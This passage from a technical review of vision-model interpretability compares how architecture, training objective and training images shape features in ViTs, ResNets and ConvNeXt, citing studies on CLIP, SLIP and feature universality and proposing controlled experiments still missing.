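The models in each row differ mainly in architecture, though the supervised models also followed different training recipes. The models in each column differ in both training images and objective. The two architectures made similar kinds of mistakes when they had the same type of training. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the ViT relied on shape more often than ConvNeXt. CLIP training made both rely more on shape and narrowed the gap between them. How a model weighs shape against texture therefore depends on both architecture and training. However, Vishniakov and colleagues measured behaviour, which doesn't show what the units detect, since a model can have a complete family of curve detectors and still classify by texture.

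*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of the original CLIP ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, then found the feature that best matched the response of each small region of the visual cortex in eight people. The average similarity was 0.231 for the ResNet and 0.233 for the ViT, while four ViTs trained in other ways scored between 0.198 and 0.225. On this measure, training mattered more than architecture. But two networks can match the brain equally well with different features, and a wider layer gets a larger dictionary of features, which makes a good match more likely by chance.

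### Same architecture, different objective

Walmer and colleagues compare six training methods on the same ViT design, but the training images vary. For example, the supervised model was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and CLIP learned from images with captions. The catalogue of features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* has the same limitation.

The best-controlled test of the effect of captions uses SLIP, a family of ViTs all trained on the same 15 million images. They were trained by matching altered copies of each image (SimCLR), by matching images with captions as in CLIP, or by both. Mahner and colleagues included nine of these models. The ones trained only with captions had the lowest universality scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine models, the test could have missed even a large effect.

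They found a clearer effect in 25 ResNet-50s that learned different tasks from the same photographs of building interiors. When they left out two tasks that had no close relatives, the type of task accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in universality. Object and scene classification scored highest, and tasks such as removing noise scored lowest. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality across all models. The objective can still matter a lot within one architecture, and the ResNet-50 result is a reason to be cautious about calling a feature universal when all the models that have it learned to recognize objects.

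### Same design and objective, different images

Raghu and colleagues also varied the amount of data, training the same ViT designs on parts of the 300-million-image collection and on all of it. With only 3 percent of the images, the lower layers were very similar to those of models trained on the full collection, while the higher layers needed far more data. Early features such as curves should therefore be less sensitive to the amount of data than late ones. However, 3 percent is about nine million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet, so the result doesn't show what happens with ImageNet alone.

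Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models that shared the ViT-L/14 design and training objective but were trained on different web collections. The models' universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. Six models trained on the standard ImageNet also had about the same scores as six similar models trained on the larger version.

Training on a narrow collection of images gave a different result. Among four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. This nearly twofold gap suggests that a broad collection of photographs can be replaced by another broad one, but not by a narrow one. Mahner and colleagues instead conclude that the choice of data made no substantial difference.

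### Comparisons still missing

These studies control the training conditions but don't test named features, and the studies that do test them rarely have such controls. No published study appears to do both for any of the four original findings in vision transformers. Suitable models already exist for most of the missing experiments.

| Finding to test | Models to compare | Factor | What researchers have compared so far |
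|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | ResNet-50 and ViT, both trained with DINO on ImageNet | Architecture | Correlated units |
| High-low frequency detectors | ConvNeXt and ViT, both trained as CLIP on the same pairs | Architecture | Accuracy, errors, use of shape |
| Specialization of heads | One ViT design trained on ImageNet or Places365 | Images | Apparently nothing |
| Multimodal neurons | CLIP's ResNets and ViTs | Architecture | Separate studies with different methods |
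| Multimodal neurons | SLIP's ViTs, with and without captions | Objective | Broad dimensions |

ConvNeXt would be especially useful for studying the early features. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, but its patches are smaller (4×4 pixels) and it then uses convolution instead of attention. If its curve detectors failed whenever a curve crossed a patch border, the patch grid would be a likely cause. If they worked at every position but a ViT's did not, attention or the ViT's larger patches would be more likely causes.

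The SLIP models offer the control that the search for multimodal neurons still lacks, because they were trained with and without captions on the same images, using the same architecture. If only the caption-trained models had units that passed the test with photographs, drawings and written words, captions would be the likely cause. If neither version had such units, the result would be less conclusive, because these models learned from 15 million images and CLIP learned from 400 million.

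Each of these comparisons also needs several training runs per model. If two ViTs that differ only in their random starting weights give different results for a feature as often as a ViT and a ResNet do, the differences between the ViT and the ResNet are not evidence of an effect of architecture.
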